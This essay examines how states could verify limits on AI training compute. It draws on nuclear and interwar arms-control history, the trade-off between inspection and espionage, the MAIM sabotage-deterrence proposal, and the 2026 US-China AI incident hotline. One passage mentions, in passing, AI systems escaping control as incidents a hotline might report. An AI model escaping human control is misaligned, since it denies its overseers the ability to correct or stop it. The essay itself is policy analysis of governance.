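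Inspectors also learn military secrets, which would help the watching state in a conflict. If every ten percentage points of extra detection would shift 0.1 units from the watched state to the watching state, a deal is possible at any detection probability between 56% and 92%. If the shift is 0.2 units, no deal is possible, because the watching state needs a detection probability of at least 70% and the watched state can safely allow no more than 56%.

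If inspections revealed nothing a rival could exploit, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the watched state could let inspectors look as closely as necessary. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring produces no false alarms, but note that these would make deals harder to sustain, since a state that obeyed the rules might be punished anyway.

### Palaces, battleships and missiles

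Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections. The most bitter disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. The same office also protected Saddam. The United States was then helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

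Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only intrusive inspections could have verified a limit. Britain resisted such inspections because they would have shown how weak its forces were. One minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

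In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, with monitoring that limited what each side had to reveal. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later settled on fewer sites and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

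Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, though it may not have caused all of that spending.

Nuclear history is also somewhat encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest system for verifying each of three kinds of agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. This record would not include violations that nobody discovered, and weaker systems did miss secret nuclear sites. But nearly all states have agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A list of data centres would be no more sensitive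 than these disclosures.

### Between a missile silo and a brewery

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how cooperation between states depends on two properties of a technology: how easily outsiders can distinguish its military use from its civilian use, and how deeply it is integrated into civilian industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspectors who examine it may also learn a company's trade secrets.

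| Technology | Can a rival tell military from civilian use? | Integration with civilian industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships between the wars | Easily | Low | Limits without inspectors |
| Missiles in silos | Easily, by satellite | Low | Limits checked by satellite |
| Aircraft between the wars | With difficulty | High | No limits |
| Biotechnology | With great difficulty | High | A ban on weapons, with no inspection system |
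| Large AI data centres | The building is visible, but its use is not | High | No limits so far |

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, places AI data centres between the extremes. He points out that a large cluster of chips is visible, but it may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes alike.

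To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Small sites are even harder to monitor, because a 1-megawatt site may be as hard to identify as a fermenter used to make biological weapons, while a 100-megawatt data centre is almost as easy to spot as a missile silo.

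### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, and each visit would also have been a chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

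Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist. Suppose ten tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a test. Three inspections would have a 30% chance of catching it, and seven would have a 70% chance. By Becker's condition, a 30% chance is enough to deter a state that would lose its gain if caught and expects a further penalty of more than 2.3 times that gain. At 70%, a penalty of 0.43 times the gain is enough. Scientists can estimate the detection probability, but how much a government would suffer if caught is a political question.

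Nancy Gallagher, the historian Daley relies on for this dispute, found that monitoring capability alone does not determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how far anyone could exploit it depended on uncertain assumptions. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be and what would happen to a state caught cheating.

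Opponents of a limit on training compute could likewise ask how small an undeclared run inspectors must be able to find, how soon they must find it, and how to count a run spread over several countries. Some of these questions would expose real defects, but others would be attempts to kill the agreement by setting a standard that no method could meet.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is a problem mainly because the trade-off is severe. Hawks on one side demand more inspections than the other side can safely accept, and they would have less to object to if inspections revealed fewer secrets. The 1987 missile treaty supports both views. Better procedures meant that inspections revealed less, as Coe and Vaynman would expect. But the severity of the trade-off was also partly a political judgement, since Soviet political leaders came to see inspections as less dangerous once they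 concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

Verification also matters only if both states might want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must first be open to an agreement in principle, and that today's nuclear powers do not seem to be. However, an analysis in War on the Rocks found that states have agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones.

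### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality. Each superpower could destroy the other, and a few extra missiles would not have changed that. A lead in AI, however, might become permanent. If the leading state believes this, it has little reason to tell its rival what it is building, even though the rival would want to know. Daley therefore thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

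Compute is also a less stable quantity to monitor than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, and the amount needed for a bomb stays roughly constant. The compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by a factor of three every year, in which case the parties would have to keep renegotiating the limit. Each renegotiation would give opponents another opportunity to call the agreement unverifiable.

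Private companies own most of the relevant machines and secrets. Although governments would be the ones signing an AI agreement, cloud providers, chipmakers and laboratories would have to carry out much of it, and each has its own reasons to resist. Nuclear inspectors also deal with private firms, but the missile treaties mostly covered weapons owned by the governments that signed them.

An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the treaty's verification system later used their work. Technical cooperation can therefore come before political agreement, but an AI agreement could not wait two decades.

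### Better analysis reveals more

Better monitoring may ease the trade-off. Better satellites made some Cold War agreements possible. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but succeeded in later talks, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. Satellites don't need the watched state's consent, so that state reveals nothing new by signing an agreement.

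Daley argues that when monitoring does require consent, better analysis can make agreement less likely. Software that is good at finding forbidden training runs is also good at drawing other conclusions from the same data. Even if each report shows only that a site kept within its limit, a series of them, combined with power use, satellite images and job advertisements, might reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model. A state that fears this will provide less data. Its rival, now less sure that the state is complying, asks for more access, which increases the state's fear of spying.

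Whether the room for agreement shrinks depends on how much information leaks for each added point of detection. In the numerical example, a tool that doubled both the extra detection and the leakage from each visit would leave the acceptable range at 56% to 92%, and inspectors could make fewer visits. A tool that doubled only the leakage would eliminate the range.

Leakage may grow faster because stored data keep some of their value for espionage after they have lost most of their value for enforcement. The watched state has to consider that a rival's software five years from now may extract further secrets about the state's industry from the same data. If that software also finds an old violation, the discovery comes long after the model was finished.

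Daley gives no measurements, and he assumes that both states want a limited exchange of warnings. His argument is a good reason to test what information a monitoring method leaks, but it is weak evidence that any particular method leaks too much.

### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that inspectors learn whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The watched state must be able to check what the equipment collected, what the inspectors kept and whom they told, rather than rely on a promise to ignore everything else they see. The factory sensor in the missile treaty worked on a similar principle, and the privacy-preserving checks now being developed for AI chips have the same aim.

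Even narrow answers can reveal secrets if inspectors ask for them often. A device that reports once a year whether a site has exceeded its limit reveals little about how the site works. If devices at 200 sites report every hour, they produce 1.75 million answers a year, and the rival may learn a good deal from their timing. Combining or delaying the answers would protect more secrets, but violations would take longer to detect. Daley therefore wants researchers to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeatedly and when a rival combines the answers with other sources.

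Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks. Daley says it is still a conjecture that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Filters on the inspectors' equipment also cannot restrict what the rival's spies and satellites learn.

A neutral body, rather than the rival, could hold the data. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off, because the body would report only whether a state was complying. Both states would have to trust the body to report violations honestly and keep spies out. The CIA's penetration of inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not trust it.

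Daley proposes making "adequate" harder to redefine by having the parties agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating a system has to detect. Independent teams would test the system and publish error ranges while keeping sensitive methods secret. An opponent who raised a new objection late in the negotiations would have to support it with tested evidence. The parties would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but they could base their arguments on the published figures.

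### Sabotage instead of agreement

A state that can't get an agreement might try to restrain its rivals with a threat, which itself requires no inspectors or treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Every state expects this, so none makes the attempt.

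It does require timely intelligence. Nuclear retaliation can follow an attack that everyone has seen, but sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its system. Suppose the saboteur recognises the project in time with probability d, and the sabotage then works with probability s. If success would bring the rival a gain G and sabotage would cost it K, the threat deters the rival only when

ds > G / (G + K)

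If dominance is worth 100 units to a rival and it would lose 20 if its project were ruined, then ds, the chance that a saboteur both notices the project and succeeds in ruining it, has to exceed 83% to deter the rival. A saboteur that is 80% likely to notice and 80% likely to succeed reaches only 64%. Iklé's objection applies here, because sabotage mostly puts the rival back where it started. Threatening something worse, such as war, would raise K, the rival's loss, but the rival might not believe the threat.

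The threat of attack gives no protection against a project that goes undetected, and false alarms may start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80% of such years and in 5% of the others. Only about a quarter of their alarms would be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not making a bid. Over ten years, a rival that never made a bid would have a 40% chance of being attacked at least once, so restraint would not keep it safe.

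Critics of MAIM have concentrated on the difficulty of observing a rival's progress towards superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on states observing each other in this way, and that doing so reliably is harder than its authors acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could reliably stop progress.

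Choosing a red line is difficult because the visible signs are poor measures of danger. A state could threaten to sabotage any data centre above a certain size, since satellites can often estimate size, but many such sites would be harmless. It could instead threaten any project that is close to superintelligence, but a photograph of a building does not show what the models inside can do. Spies or intercepted messages might reveal this, if the information reaches the right people in time.

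In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that the original proposal starts from the expectation that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the task is to make the situation more stable. This is a fair reply to critics who think states would do nothing, but it does not solve the problem of observation, since a state determined to act may still not know when to.

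The threat could also make observation harder. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres, spread them out and refuse inspections, because a rival could use a list of sites to choose targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, sabotage raises the value of what inspectors learn, which worsens the trade-off. Large projects would remain partly visible because they need so much power and so many people. MAIM is therefore more credible against them than against a small project that has found a more efficient method.

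### A hotline without inspectors

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about inspecting each other's data centres. After their presidents met in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The two official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

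On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expects the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

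Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 28 November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

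A rule requiring officers to consider a target themselves, rather than merely approve a computer's recommendation, would be exceptionally hard to verify. Satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos, but not how an officer made a decision. The evidence would be in military software and command records, which both countries would be especially reluctant to show each other.

The incident channel requires much less disclosure, since each government would reveal only what it chose to. It therefore poses little threat to security but also provides little assurance. It is better suited to reporting AI systems that escape control than forbidden training, because a government may want to tell a rival that an attack was an accident but has no reason to report its own secret project.

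A government also cannot pass on a warning it has not received. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the United States, the binding reporting duties are currently in state laws. In the Medicare case, a hotline between governments could not have helped until OpenAI had recorded the breach.

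By the end of November, neither government appeared to have announced a formal session of the dialogue or a working channel. The presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Disputes over AI chips and export controls continue, and Trump has said the United States opposes any global regulation of AI.

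Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He said China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up. Baker's history gives somewhat more reason for hope, because all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. But even those early systems let outsiders check something, which the AI channel so far does not.
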